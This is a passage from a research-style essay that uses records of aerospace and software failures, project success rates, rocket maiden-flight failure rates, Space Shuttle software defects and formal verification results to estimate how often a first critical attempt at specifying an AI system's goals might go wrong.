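Lutz and Mikulski studied a few missions in depth, while *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, by NASA's technical fellow for software, Lorraine Prokop, covers 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023. Nine tenths were in aerospace and the rest in medicine and commerce. Two NASA teams searched the public record for cases in which software behaved unexpectedly and might, in hindsight, have been written differently. Seven incidents killed people, and 19 more ended in the loss of a vehicle or mission.

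The teams judged that extra code could have prevented 22 of the incidents, or 40 percent. They attributed only ten, or 18 percent, to programming mistakes in the usual sense, such as a typing error or two processes interfering with each other. (The paper's abstract gives 16 percent, but its table supports 18.) One incident was in both groups. The remaining 24 included wrong settings, mistaken commands from operators, and code whose logic was wrong for the task.

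Missing code differs slightly from a missing requirement. Prokop acknowledges that one could equate them, but thinks real requirements are never detailed enough to prevent many of these errors. In 2007, the computers of F-22 fighters crashed when the aircraft crossed the International Date Line. Prokop asks whether somebody should have written a requirement about crossing the date line, or whether a realistic test flight would have been a better way to find the problem. The same question applies to specifying an AI's goals. If nobody can list every relevant situation in advance, developers have to rely on tests to find the ones they missed, and an attempt without realistic tests is much more dangerous.

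The teams judged 16 percent of the incidents to be "unknown-unknowns", which nobody could have discovered beforehand with reasonable effort. All of these are among the 22 incidents with missing code but are a minority of that group, so the teams thought people could reasonably have foreseen most of the gaps. These are hindsight judgments, as Prokop says, and hindsight makes most accidents look more foreseeable than they were.

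In 47 of the 55 incidents (85 percent), the software produced wrong output rather than stopping. Restarting the computer would have helped in only four. This is some evidence against the suggestion, made in the 2015 discussion of Cotton-Barratt's proposal, that errors would mostly leave an AI unable to function. But the evidence is weaker than the 85 percent figure suggests, because the teams collected only incidents that did harm or nearly did, which excludes programs that crashed harmlessly and restarted. It also excludes flights on which the software worked, so the study gives the share of failures that were of each kind but, like Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's list, not the rate at which software fails.

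Backup programs protect less against requirements errors than one might hope. Prokop cites an experiment by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) in which programmers wrote several versions of a program from the same specification. More than one version failed on the same case substantially more often than if the failures had been independent. She therefore recommends building a backup system from different requirements and testing it separately. Several AI systems trained toward the same faulty objective could have a similar weakness, because they would all share the mistake.

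### Mars Polar Lander

In one incident on Prokop's list, investigators think a single missing requirement caused otherwise working software to fail. NASA launched Mars Polar Lander in January 1999 to study the planet's surface and dig for ice. The lander was supposed to descend by parachute, fire its engines to slow down, and switch them off when it touched the ground.

1. Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect the ground. The legs unfolded while the lander was still on its parachute, and the jolt made at least one sensor give a false signal.
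2. The software accepted a signal as a touchdown if it lasted for two consecutive readings. The false signal lasted long enough, so the software recorded that the lander had landed.
3. At a height of 40 meters, the software began using the touchdown record to decide when to stop the engines.
4. The record already showed a touchdown, so the software stopped the engines at once. The lander fell and hit the ground at 22 meters per second, or about 50 miles per hour.

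The speed and height come from the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, and the two-reading rule from SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*. Leveson notes in an analysis of spacecraft accidents that the software had to shut the engines down within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, so the designers had a reason to make it react quickly.

In *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*, Young told Congress that the software was not required to clear any false signal before using the sensors to decide whether the lander had landed. An instruction to erase the touchdown record at 40 meters would have been enough, because the legs would already have been in place.

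People on the project knew about the false signals. Dr. Dobb's reports that there was a requirement to ignore them, but that it did not specifically describe the signals that came from unfolding the legs. It also reports that the requirement never reached the specification the programmers worked from, and that they did not know such switches often give false readings. The knowledge was lost before it reached the people writing the code, which is the failure between teams that Lutz had found on Voyager and Galileo six years earlier.

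Testing could still have exposed the problem. Engineers tested the whole lander, but the false signals did not appear because a design error had left the touchdown sensors wired incorrectly. The engineers corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001) adds that no test plan called for checking that the lander was immune to false signals. A plan based on the requirements was unlikely to include this check, since the requirements left out that immunity too.

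Nobody can be sure that this destroyed the lander, because it sent no data during its descent. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) found the evidence for early engine shutdown compelling but could not rule out other causes, such as damage to the heat shield from a tiny meteoroid. Young considered early shutdown almost certain if the lander got as far as firing its engines.

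This was a critical try, and it fits the argument about AI better than most software failures do, because the software correctly followed incomplete instructions. But the omission was ordinary. Prokop's teams did not class it as an unknown-unknown, and repeating one test would probably have revealed it. The case is evidence that careful organizations miss things on critical tries, but it doesn't show that these misses were inevitable.

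### Disagreement over the share of requirements errors

A reviewer could class the lander's loss as a requirements error, a communication failure between teams, or a testing mistake. Researchers who sort hundreds of errors face the same choice with each one, which helps explain why their studies disagree.

Several studies support Lutz. In *Software Requirements*, an early study from the defense contractor TRW, Bell and Thayer analyzed the requirements for two very different types of software and found that the problems were important and surprisingly similar. *A case history analysis of software error cause-effect relationships* (1991) traced about 700 errors in four commercial products for measurement and control. The four main causes it identified were all misunderstandings, two about the interface between hardware and software and two about what the system or one of its modules was supposed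 to do. An article published by NASA (2013) reports on a review of 130 root causes of software problems in spacecraft, most of which came from an inadequate understanding of requirements and design, not from coding errors.

A presentation published by NASA (2016) reports a conflicting result. In the change requests it analyzed, faults in coding, interfaces and integration were about as common as faults in requirements and design, or more common. The conflict is partly due to how the faults were grouped. The presentation groups interface faults with coding, while the 1991 study and the 2013 article treat a misunderstood interface as a failure to understand what the software had to do. If a programmer sends a value in feet to a component that expects meters, the presentation's grouping makes this a fault on the coding side, while the other two sources' grouping makes it a misunderstanding.

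Lutz's conclusion was about dangerous errors, and she found that other errors more often began in design. A study that counts every change request could therefore find a smaller share of requirements errors without contradicting her. On the available evidence, requirements errors are probably a substantial minority of all defects and a larger share of the dangerous ones. The claim that most software failures come from bad requirements is too strong as a general rule.

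### The cost of late fixes

Software engineers have long given another reason to get requirements right early, which is that mistakes cost more to fix later. Barry Boehm, co-author of the top-10 list on reducing defects, claimed that fixing a problem after delivery costs 20 to 100 times as much as fixing it at the start. This is plausible because by then people have built designs, code, tests and manuals on top of the mistake. If late fixes are that much harder, a wrong requirement becomes partly locked in long before a system is released.

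In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues tested whether delay makes problems harder to resolve, using data from 171 software projects around the world between 2006 and 2014. They believed it was the largest study of the question at the time. They found no evidence that problems took consistently or substantially more effort to resolve in a later phase than soon after they were introduced. They concluded that delay may still add effort in some projects, but that the effect is not constant and engineers should stop treating it as a universal truth.

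If late corrections always took 100 times as much effort as early ones, AI developers would have a strong reason to leave a somewhat faulty goal in place even while they could still change it. The newer data weaken this version of the analogy between software and AI. They don't cover mistakes that nobody could correct, because a study of repair effort can include only problems that somebody repaired.

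Engineers have sometimes worked around failures in flight by changing a spacecraft's software. When Galileo's large antenna failed to open, they reprogrammed one of its computers to compress its scientific data so that less would be lost. When Deep Space 1 lost the device it used to find its orientation, they sent software that used its camera instead. Both spacecraft could still receive new software after the failure. If the account of Mars Polar Lander is correct, its software recorded a false touchdown during the descent, when engineers were receiving no data that could have alerted them.

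## How often large projects and first attempts succeed

Surveys of whole projects give a success rate, which collections of recorded errors do not. Published rates for software range from 2 to 90 percent, mostly because the surveys define success differently and cover different kinds of project. Few of them measure whether the finished software did the right thing. The first flight of a new rocket is closer to a first attempt that has to succeed. Between a tenth and three quarters of these flights have failed, depending on which ones one counts.

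### The CHAOS reports

The most widely quoted figures come from the Standish Group's *Chaos Report*, which the US research firm first published in 1994. The firm surveyed 365 IT executives and counted a project as successful only if it finished on time and within budget, with every feature in the original plan. By this standard, 16.2 percent of projects succeeded. Companies cancelled another 31.1 percent. The remaining 52.7 percent were "challenged", meaning the software went into use, but late, over budget and with features missing.

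There are good reasons to distrust the survey. It reported an average cost overrun of 189 percent, while Jørgensen and Moløkken, in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns*, found three peer-reviewed surveys from 1984 to 1992 with averages of 33 or 34 percent. Part of the gap may come from confusing total cost with overrun, since a project that costs 189 percent of its estimate has overrun by only 89 percent, and the firm's own breakdown implies an average close to that. The sample is a more serious problem. Jørgensen and Moløkken found that the firm later described asking executives to "share failure stories". If the executives did so, the 16.2 percent success rate is too low. The firm would not explain how it had selected projects, because it considered that information part of its business.

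Eveleens and Verhoef objected to the definition of success. In *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (2010), they applied it to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 real projects and got figures that did not reflect how those projects had gone. The definition compares each project with its own forecast, so a company that habitually doubles its estimates will look more successful than one that estimates honestly.

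The Standish Group's *CHAOS Report 2015* covers more than 25,000 projects. Of the small projects, 61 percent succeeded, compared with 6 percent of the largest and 2 percent of those that were both large and complex.

This edition also stopped requiring a successful project to deliver its planned features and instead required it to satisfy the customer. The success rate for 2015 was 36 percent under the old definition and 29 percent under the new one. So at least 7 of every 36 projects that were on time, on budget and on target, or about a fifth, left the customer dissatisfied. These projects are the closest the CHAOS figures come to measuring wrong goals, because developers built roughly what somebody had specified and it was not what the customer wanted.

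Projects with precise goals succeeded 22 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for projects with vague goals. The Standish Group had expected the opposite. The group suggests that teams do better when they can adapt, because business objectives change during a project. Developers who could not correct an AI's goals later would be unable to adapt in this way. But projects with vague goals may also have succeeded more often just because vague goals are easier to satisfy.

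### Cost overruns

Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think*, compared budgets with actual costs for 1,471 IT projects, 92 percent of them at public agencies. The average overrun was 27 percent, but the one in six projects they called "black swans" went over budget by 200 percent on average.

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues later collected a larger sample for *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022), with estimated and actual costs for 4,677 projects. The median project came in on budget, and overruns were about as common as underruns. That is a better record than in Moløkken and Jørgensen's *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, where 60 to 80 percent of projects overran. But the mean cost was 1.8 times the estimate, because a few projects had very large overruns. The worst was a small job budgeted at $1,500 that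 cost $425,000.

Overruns above a certain size follow a power law. Among projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the share that cost more than *x* times their estimate is about (*x*/2)^−1.3. So about 12 percent of these projects should cost more than ten times their estimate, and 5 percent more than twenty times. A normal distribution would make such cases practically impossible. A power law with this exponent also has no finite variance, so adding one extreme project can noticeably change the average of a large sample.

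The true record is probably worse, because only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached shared their data and the sample leaves out cancelled projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that extreme overruns happen because a problem in one component causes problems in others that depend on it. They showed in a simulation that this could produce the pattern, but they did not show that it does so in real projects.

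The distribution of overruns, with its few extreme cases, resembles the weak form of the argument about AI goals, but an overrun is a different kind of harm. Flyvbjerg and colleagues distinguish how well a project keeps to its budget and schedule from whether the system meets its users' needs, and they measure only the first. A project can easily do well on one and badly on the other. Flyvbjerg and Budzier present Emirates Bank's new banking system as a success story because the team delivered it even though a merger doubled the size of the project. The project finished 7 percent late and 18 percent over budget, so it was not a success by the 1994 CHAOS definition.

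Projects look much more successful when surveys ask about the product. Varajão and Trigo, in *Assessing IT Project Success*, surveyed managers of 193 completed projects, and 90 percent rated their project above the midpoint of the scale. Clients were still using the results of 82 percent of the projects. By contrast, the CHAOS report for 2020 classed only 31 percent of projects as successful. The 90 percent figure is surely too high, because the managers were grading their own work and the survey excluded unfinished projects. Even so, many projects that miss a deadline evidently produce software that people want.

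### Large projects and their remaining defects

Jones's comparison of about 250 large projects from 1995 to 2004 links success to defects. Each program had at least 10,000 function points, or about 1.25 million statements in the programming language C. About 25 projects met their targets for schedule, cost and quality. Another 50 or so ran over by less than 35 percent, and about 175 had major delays or overruns or were never finished.

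| | Successful projects | Unsuccessful projects |
|---|---|---|
| Defects per function point | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Removed before delivery | 95% | 80% |
| Defects delivered, at 10,000 function points | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Serious defects delivered | 200 | 2,800 |

The unsuccessful projects delivered 14 times as many serious defects as the successful ones, although Jones had removal data for only about a dozen of the unsuccessful projects. Even a successful project delivered about 200 serious defects. A 10 percent success rate for large projects is therefore far too optimistic if the strong form of the argument is right, but it could be too pessimistic if the weak form is right, since many of the failures were merely late or expensive.

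### Maiden flights of new rockets

Rocket builders can test engines on the ground and simulate a flight, but only a launch tests the complete rocket in flight. The Space Review's *First flight facts* counts 29 new rockets that first flew between January 1980 and March 2002, excluding those derived directly from existing ones. Fourteen of these first flights failed, including any that left their cargo in the wrong orbit. The failure rate was 33 percent for companies that had built rockets before and 73 percent for newcomers. Given the totals, those rates must correspond to 6 of 18 flights and 8 of 11.

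Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, used a much broader class. They counted a rocket as new even if its builder had only changed an engine or an upper stage, and they included second flights. They considered only US builders with at least five successful launches. Of the 151 flights in this class, 15 failed.

Other counts come from Slingshot Aerospace's *2024 launch failure rate improves despite late losses*, Seradata's *Analysis and Data* (2013), the US nonprofit Aerospace Corporation, and an earlier article in The Space Review.

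| Flights counted | Failures | Failure rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All orbital launches in 2024 | 8 of 259 | 3% | Slingshot Aerospace |
| First and second flights, new or modified rockets, experienced US builders | 15 of 151 | 10% | Cross and Vesely |
| First flights of brand-new rockets, 2000 to 2013 | 3 of 10 | 30% | Seradata |
| First flights of new rockets, experienced builders | 6 of 18 | 33% | The Space Review |
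| First flights of small rockets | 4 of 11 | 36% | Aerospace Corporation |
| First orbital attempts of each rocket family, to 2006 | 21 of 48, plus 2 partial | 44% | The Space Review |
| First flights of new rockets, all builders | 14 of 29 | 48% | The Space Review |
| First flights of new rockets, new builders | 8 of 11 | 73% | The Space Review |

Much of the difference between 10 percent and 48 percent comes from how much of the rocket has already been tested in flight. If a builder changes one engine on a rocket that has flown many times, most of the rocket has already been tested. Cross and Vesely estimated the chance that a hypothetical rocket with five liquid-fuel engines and two solid-fuel motors would fail on its first flight. Their estimate is 13.4 percent if every part is untried, and about 9 percent if the solid motors, the upper-stage engines and some of the steering have a good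 record on other rockets. They give no such credit for the electronics and software, reasoning that the software will be unique to the new rocket.

Builders also learn from flights that fail, but a first critical try has to succeed without this kind of learning. The Space Review found that new rockets took at least eight launches to reach the average failure rate, and some never did because their makers abandoned them. *Approaches to lowering the cost of large space telescopes* (2023) reports that SpaceX's Falcon 1 first succeeded on its fourth attempt, and that a team's success rate with small satellites rises significantly after several missions.

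Even maiden flights are better evidence of how often people build things correctly than of how often they choose the right goal. Everyone involved knows which orbit the rocket should reach. The 15 failures that Cross and Vesely counted were in engines, steering, electronics and the mechanisms that separate a rocket's stages or open its nose cone. Some may have begun with a requirements error, but none of the rockets completed a mission that turned out to be the wrong one.

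### First landings on Mars and the Moon

Landing on another planet is harder to rehearse than a launch, because engineers cannot reproduce the planet's gravity, air and ground together. *Mars Missions Failure Report Assortment* (Biswal and Annavarapu, 2019) reports setbacks in 26 of 44 Mars missions. That total includes both orbiters and landers, and both first and later attempts. Of the first landers to reach Mars from the Soviet Union, the United States, Europe and China, two of four worked. The Soviet lander crashed in 1971, and Europe's Beagle 2 never made contact after its descent in 2003. The American Viking 1 landed safely in 1976, as did China's lander in 2021.

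The chance to make late corrections may explain this split better than experience does, since the Soviet Union had already landed spacecraft on both the Moon and Venus. Viking 1 went into orbit first, and when its pictures showed that the planned site was too rough, NASA postponed the landing and picked another. The Soviet lander arrived during a huge dust storm, and its controllers had no way to make it wait. But four landings are too few to establish this.

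Apollo 11 landed two people on the Moon at the first attempt in July 1969 and brought them home, but NASA had already rehearsed most of the mission. Five uncrewed Surveyor spacecraft had landed on the Moon. Apollo 8 had taken a crew into lunar orbit, Apollo 9 had tested the lander in Earth orbit, and Apollo 10 had flown it to within about 15 kilometers of the lunar surface. Only the final descent, the landing and the takeoff were new to a crew. Neil Armstrong could still correct the plan during the descent, and he steered past a field of boulders that the computer was guiding the lander toward.

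The program had also had a fatal accident in testing before the first landing. In January 1967 a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test, and NASA redesigned the spacecraft afterwards. Six of the seven attempted landings succeeded, and the crew of Apollo 13, the one that failed, survived. Apollo 11 shows that an organization can succeed at something very complicated the first time it does the whole thing. It is weak evidence of how often that happens, because a mission with only an even chance of success would have succeeded half the time, and people cite Apollo 11 because it worked.

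### Choosing a reference class

Forecasting from past cases works well when the cases are similar. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, tested this method on real projects and found that it predicted cost and duration better than the standard methods. But failure rates for rockets range from 3 to 73 percent depending on which class of past cases is used, so a forecaster who picks the class after seeing the rates can get almost any answer.

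US regulators require a company launching a rocket with fewer than two previous flights to estimate the chance of failure from earlier vehicles "developed and launched or reentered in similar circumstances", and to justify its choice of vehicles. The Federal Aviation Administration's draft guidance, *Probability of Failure Analysis*, explains how to judge similarity. The company should compare the vehicles' designs, how rigorously their makers looked for weaknesses before flight, and the makers' experience and safety practices. It should have a logical reason for each criterion and check that the resulting groups of vehicles differ by more than chance. It can give less weight to vehicles that are only partly similar.

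Separating experienced builders from new ones is reasonable because inexperience is a plausible cause of failure, but some doubt remains. If inexperience made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between 6 of 18 and 8 of 11 would still appear by chance about 6 percent of the time.

The same criteria don't clearly place AI in one class. Developers usually build a new model with methods similar to those they used for the last one, which favors the class of modified rockets and a failure rate near 10 percent. If the first AI able to do irreversible harm differs in kind from everything before it, the class of new rockets fits better, and perhaps also the class of new builders, since nobody has experience with such a system. People will choose a class according to how they already expect AI to develop, so the base rate they use will mostly reflect that expectation.

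The success rate of first attempts also depends on how serious a failure would be. The FAA notes that companies with a "fail fast" approach lose more of their early flights than those that try to remove weaknesses before launch. Many rocket builders could lose a first flight and build another. If AI developers knew that they could not recover from a failure, they might rehearse as thoroughly as NASA did for Apollo 11, and the record of maiden flights would then overstate the risk. They would be less likely to take that care if they were racing one another or did not recognize the critical attempt when it came.

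## What the most careful software projects achieve

The Space Shuttle's flight software, on which lives depended, is the usual example of a large program with very few defects. By the mid-1990s new versions had about one known error each, but only after some 15 years of repairs. Other projects have proved mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. In both cases, many of the remaining errors were in the requirements or in assumptions about the conditions the program would run in.

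### How the Shuttle group worked

The Shuttle's main program controlled the spacecraft's engines, steering and landing. The National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) puts its length at about 420,000 lines, with another 1.4 million lines of software for building and testing it. About 275 people supported the work, first at IBM and then at the companies that bought the group. Four computers ran identical copies of the program and compared their results every few milliseconds, while a fifth ran a different backup program.

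*They Write the Right Stuff* (Fishman, 2007) describes the Space Shuttle software group as it was in 1996. The group's specifications filled 40,000 pages. One change, which let the Shuttle navigate by satellite, affected 6,366 lines of code and needed 2,500 pages of specifications. Programmers and testers had separate bosses and competed to find errors. Together they caught 99.9 percent of the errors before NASA received the program, compared with Jones's average of 85 percent before release.

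The group responded to each error in four steps:

1. Remove the error.
2. Identify its root cause.
3. Correct the weakness in the group's methods that had let the error through.
4. Search the rest of the program for similar errors.

In one case, a rounding mistake made the Shuttle's robot arm stop moving during crew training. This was not critical, but the programmers looked for the same calculation elsewhere and found it in eight places. Seven were harmless, but the eighth was in the routine that pointed the main antenna, where the mistake could have cut off contact with the ground at a critical time.

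After delivery, NASA spent another six to nine months testing each version with the flight hardware and training crews on it.

### A record built on repairs

According to Fishman, the last three versions had one error each, and the last 11 had 17 in total. A comparable commercial program would have had 5,000. One error in 420,000 lines is about 0.002 errors per thousand lines, about one-fortieth of Hales's estimate for very careful work. But most of each version was old code that the group had already corrected. A single error in the satellite-navigation change would be 0.16 per thousand changed lines, close to Hales's estimate.

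The counts also leave out older problems. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) reports that one mission flew with 50 waivers against the main program, each for a known problem judged to be a tolerable risk.

*Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) gives a longer history. Orr had tested the software before the Shuttle first flew in April 1981. By then the developers had sent laboratories and crew simulators 16 major releases, in which people had found 2,764 errors. Judging by later records, about 55 of those errors could have killed the crew. When the Shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, for reasons unrelated to software, the program still contained more than 300 errors that people would find over the next 25 years. If the program was already about 420,000 lines long, that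 is 0.7 errors per thousand lines, slightly more than in Fenton and Ohlsson's telephone switching system.

After almost five years of flights, the code written by the most careful programmers in the world had a fairly ordinary defect density. According to Fishman, they cut their error rate by 90 percent over the following decade.

The shuttle's first flight succeeded anyway. NASA later estimated that the flight had a 1 in 12 risk of losing the crew and vehicle, but put the risk from a software error during ascent at about 1 in 600. Orr lists four potentially fatal errors in the software on that flight, but each could take effect only if one or more engines failed in rare circumstances. This supports the weak form of the argument about AI goals over the strong form, since a critical first try succeeded despite potentially fatal defects.

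A software bug stopped the Space Shuttle's first launch attempt. *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (Garman, 1981) describes how the crew and technicians could not start the backup program about 20 minutes before the scheduled launch. The bug kept it from starting properly while the main program was running. NASA postponed the launch by two days, so the failure did no harm.

The Shuttle software's clean record owes something to luck as well as care. On June 26, 1984, a launch attempt stopped six seconds before liftoff, after the engines had started. The software at the time contained a timing error, introduced by changes since the first flight, that could have disrupted the separation of the booster rockets. Orr puts the chance of this at 1 in 6, and the crew would have had only about four seconds to switch to the backup. Engineers discovered the error the following month but at first believed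 that the hardware would tolerate it. A test in late August showed that it would not, and NASA delayed the next launch attempt by two days to correct the software.

### The errors that remained

Between 1981 and 1993, released versions of the Space Shuttle's flight software contained 16 errors that could have destroyed a Shuttle or killed its crew. The National Research Council found that eight of them were in code used on flights, though no flight encountered the conditions that would have triggered them. Twelve less serious errors caused trouble in flight, and three of those threatened the mission.

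Many of the remaining errors involved rare events. The Council quotes an earlier study in which Herbert Hecht estimated that better handling of rare conditions could have prevented over half of all failures in the sample and over two thirds of those in the most severe classes.

One such error appeared in September 1981, while the crew of the second flight was practicing an emergency landing in Spain. The simulated third engine failed about a second after the second one, and this timing caused a routine to restart before it had finished. The program then jumped to unrelated instructions, and all four computers froze because they were running identical copies with the same error. The separately written backup took over after ten seconds.

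Other errors began in the requirements. In one case, the program would not have increased the power of the other two engines if one had failed within 40 milliseconds of liftoff. It compared the number of working engines with the previous number, whose initial value programmers had set to zero instead of three. The requirements did not explicitly define that value. The error was present on 24 missions before a subcontractor's engineers noticed it while reading the code in 1988.

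Correcting a requirement could also introduce errors. In 1987 engineers found a gap in the rules for redirecting propellant in an emergency. Their first correction did not express what they meant, so they agreed on new wording, and the programmers implemented the intention as everyone understood it. But nobody had thought of a scenario in which the new version would have left the steering jets without propellant. A test laboratory found the problem before the software flew.

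The group's inspections were poorly suited to finding such mistakes. The Council found that inspectors mostly compared two descriptions of the same component, such as its requirements and its design, and generally did not check whether the requirements were right. In 1992, as the Shuttle Endeavour approached an Intelsat communications satellite, a navigation routine failed to produce an answer. The requirements had specified the precision of each stored number, and the mixture of precisions kept the calculation from settling on a result. A manager at IBM pointed out that the program "had been properly coded" and had therefore passed its tests.

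A separate contractor had already searched the program for mixed precisions and found more than 3,400. To save money, NASA had limited the detailed investigation to functions it considered critical to safety, which did not include this routine.

### Mature processes and ambiguous requirements

The Shuttle group was one of four organizations in the world with the top rating on the Capability Maturity Model, a five-level scale of discipline in software development. Organizations at level 1 improvise, while those at level 5 measure their work and continually improve it.

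*Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, by Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter, follows a company that rose from level 1 to level 5 over 20 years while building a single inventory system of 7.7 million lines. The company and its customer together graded the severity of the 7,545 defects in the study. A defect was severe if it crashed the program or made one of its functions fail. Before each project, the company and customer rated how ambiguous its requirements were.

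The researchers used a statistical model to estimate the share of defects that were severe, allowing for the size, complexity and ambiguity of each project. For defects found before the customer accepted the software, it gave these results:

| Type of project | Severe share at level 1 | Severe share at level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| More complex | 66% | 45% |
| Less complex | 61% | 60% |
| Larger | 69% | 44% |
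| Clearer requirements | 64% | 47% |

When requirements were more ambiguous, the share hardly differed between level 1 and level 5. A disciplined team can check its work against a clear statement of what the customer wants, but if the statement has several meanings, the team may carefully build the wrong thing. What people want from a general AI system would surely rate as ambiguous, so this result suggests that good engineering practice alone would help less with specifying an AI's goals than with building ordinary software.

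The result did not hold for defects found after acceptance. Each additional level reduced the chance that such a defect was severe by about 14 percentage points, and ambiguity made no significant difference to this benefit.

The study also covers only one company, and it measures the share of known defects that were severe, not the number of severe defects. Harter and colleagues cite a contrasting case at Hewlett-Packard, where severe defects were harder to eliminate than others. A nine-year improvement program there cut defect density by a factor of six, but critical and serious errors by a factor of only 2.5.

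### Proving that a program is correct

Testing checks only the inputs that somebody tries. Formal verification can cover every possible input, so it would have exposed the defect in Wolfram's small machine. Developers write the specification in exact mathematical language so that a computer can check every step of the proof that the code meets it.

Suppose a program is meant to sort a list of numbers, and the specification requires only that no number in the output be smaller than the one before it. A program that returns an empty list for every input meets this requirement, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. A proof that this useless program meets its specification would be valid, because whoever wrote the specification forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

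That requirement also has to be written carefully. If it means only that the same values must appear in both lists, the program may turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The specification has to require that each value appear exactly as many times in the output as in the input.

A program can meet this fuller specification by taking the numbers one at a time and inserting each into its place among those already sorted. The proof shows that if the first *k* numbers are in order and none has been lost, the same is true of the first *k* + 1 after the next insertion. Since a single number is always in order, the whole list is in order at the end. The computer can check this reasoning, but it cannot detect a missing requirement, so a person has to notice that an empty list is not what they wanted.

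The best-known correctness proof for a working system is for seL4, an operating system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's memory and what other programs may do. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) reports that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code took about 2.2 person-years to design and write and about 20 to verify, including work on reusable tools. At the same rate, verifying a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years.

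Proving seL4's C code correct exposed 160 bugs, of which testing, early use and automatic checks had also found only 16. An earlier stage compared an abstract specification of the kernel with a more detailed one and led to about 500 changes in the two documents. Roughly half of these corrected mistakes in the design or its algorithms. So verification can expose specification errors that make one description contradict another, but not errors that all the descriptions share. The proof also assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of assembly code worked correctly.

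### Bugs outside the proof

A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions a processor can carry out. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang and colleagues (2011) generated random programs, compiled them with several compilers and looked for differences in the results. They found more than 325 previously unknown bugs. One of the compilers was CompCert, whose central stages have a formal proof of correctness. The tests found no translation errors in those stages, though they did find some in the corresponding parts of other compilers.

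CompCert did have bugs elsewhere, some of them in an early stage that the proof did not cover. Others arose because CompCert's mathematical description of a processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in one kind of instruction. The compiler could therefore produce instructions that were correct according to the description but that the real processor could not carry out. The sorting example involved a similar omission.

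Fonseca and colleagues (2017) looked for similar gaps in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They examined three systems in which several computers cooperate over a network, each with a proof that its central rules for cooperation were correct. They found 16 bugs:

- Eleven were in code connecting the proved part to the operating system and the network.
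- Three were in the specifications.
- Two were in the tools used for verification.

None of the bugs were in the proved rules themselves. Some could crash a server or return wrong results, so they were serious for anyone relying on the proof. But the proofs had worked for the parts they covered, and the researchers used them to work out where to look for bugs.

Some proofs cover much less of a program's behavior and may rule out only memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. Avoiding memory errors is a convenient requirement because it is much the same for every program, and almost everybody agrees on what it means. But a program could meet it and still calculate the wrong answer. To rule that out, somebody has to specify the right answer for each program separately.

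### Whether correctness is only a matter of cost

*Why software has bugs* argues that bug-free code is possible but expensive. For most programs, removing every bug would cost more than the bugs do, though companies spend more on preventing errors when the errors matter more. The essay's main example is the processor, which may have a billion transistors and is usually free of bugs because its makers pay for formal verification. The essay predicts that software will become correct once people are willing to pay for correctness.

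If this is right, ordinary defect rates are a poor base rate for errors in specifying AI goals, since developers who expected a mistake to be catastrophic would have strong reason to pay for fewer defects. The Shuttle group's budget of $35 million a year, or about $83 per line of the program, supports the argument. It made the group one of the most expensive software organizations in the United States.

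Low error rates do not always require a large budget. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wrote qmail, a program for delivering email, and in 1997 offered $500 to the first person to publish a security hole in it. By 2005 more than a million servers were using qmail and nobody had tried to claim the money. He had spent years identifying programming habits that led to mistakes and redesigning his tools to eliminate them. He reported that it no longer surprised him when a new program of several thousand lines passed all its tests the first time.

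Even so, qmail had several bugs that did not affect security, and its security record did not last. In 2005 the researcher Georgi Guninski described a possible attack on computers with very large memories. Bernstein rejected it, arguing that nobody would give the affected part of qmail gigabytes of memory. In 2020 the security company Qualys demonstrated a working attack on installations where another part of qmail had no memory limit. qmail's security depended on an assumption about how people would run it, and some people ran it differently.

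The essay's other example, how rarely people hear of bugs in car software, is less convincing. Harter and colleagues mention that Jaguar recalled 68,000 cars because a software fault could shift them into reverse. Car makers had strong reasons to prevent this and still failed. Money alone does not explain the Shuttle's record, because its software group also had a single product, one knowledgeable customer and many years to correct its mistakes.

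Proof eliminates some bugs, although a common reply to the economic argument is that it only moves the risk from the program into the specification. Yang and Fonseca and their colleagues failed to find bugs in the proved code. A good specification is also often shorter than the program, as it is for sorting, so people have less to check.

The reply is right about the errors that remain. More money can pay for a longer proof or for more people to read the specification, but those people need some way to recognize a mistake. With sorting, anyone can see that an empty list is wrong. A program that recognizes faces in photographs is harder to specify because the only standard for what counts as a face is people's judgment. Its developers can measure how often it agrees with people, but they have no complete definition against which to prove it correct. A specification of what people want from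 a general AI would have the same problem.

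## From a defect count to a chance of failure

A program's chance of failure depends on how many defects it has, how many of them are critical, whether they tend to occur together, and whether anything triggers them. For a program with about 90 defects, different assumptions about the last three factors give chances of success from 1 in 20 million to 88 percent. Testing can resolve some of this uncertainty, but nobody can test long enough to confirm a very low failure rate.

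### The simplest model

Suppose that systems of some kind contain *N* defects on average, and that a fraction *q* of the defects are critical, meaning that any one of them would make a first critical try fail. The average number of critical defects is then *qN*. To find the chance that a system has none, imagine dividing it into *m* tiny pieces, each with a chance *qN*/*m* of containing a critical defect. If the pieces are independent, the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − *qN*/*m*)^*m*. As the pieces get smaller and more numerous, this approaches

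exp(−*qN*),

which means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power −*qN*.

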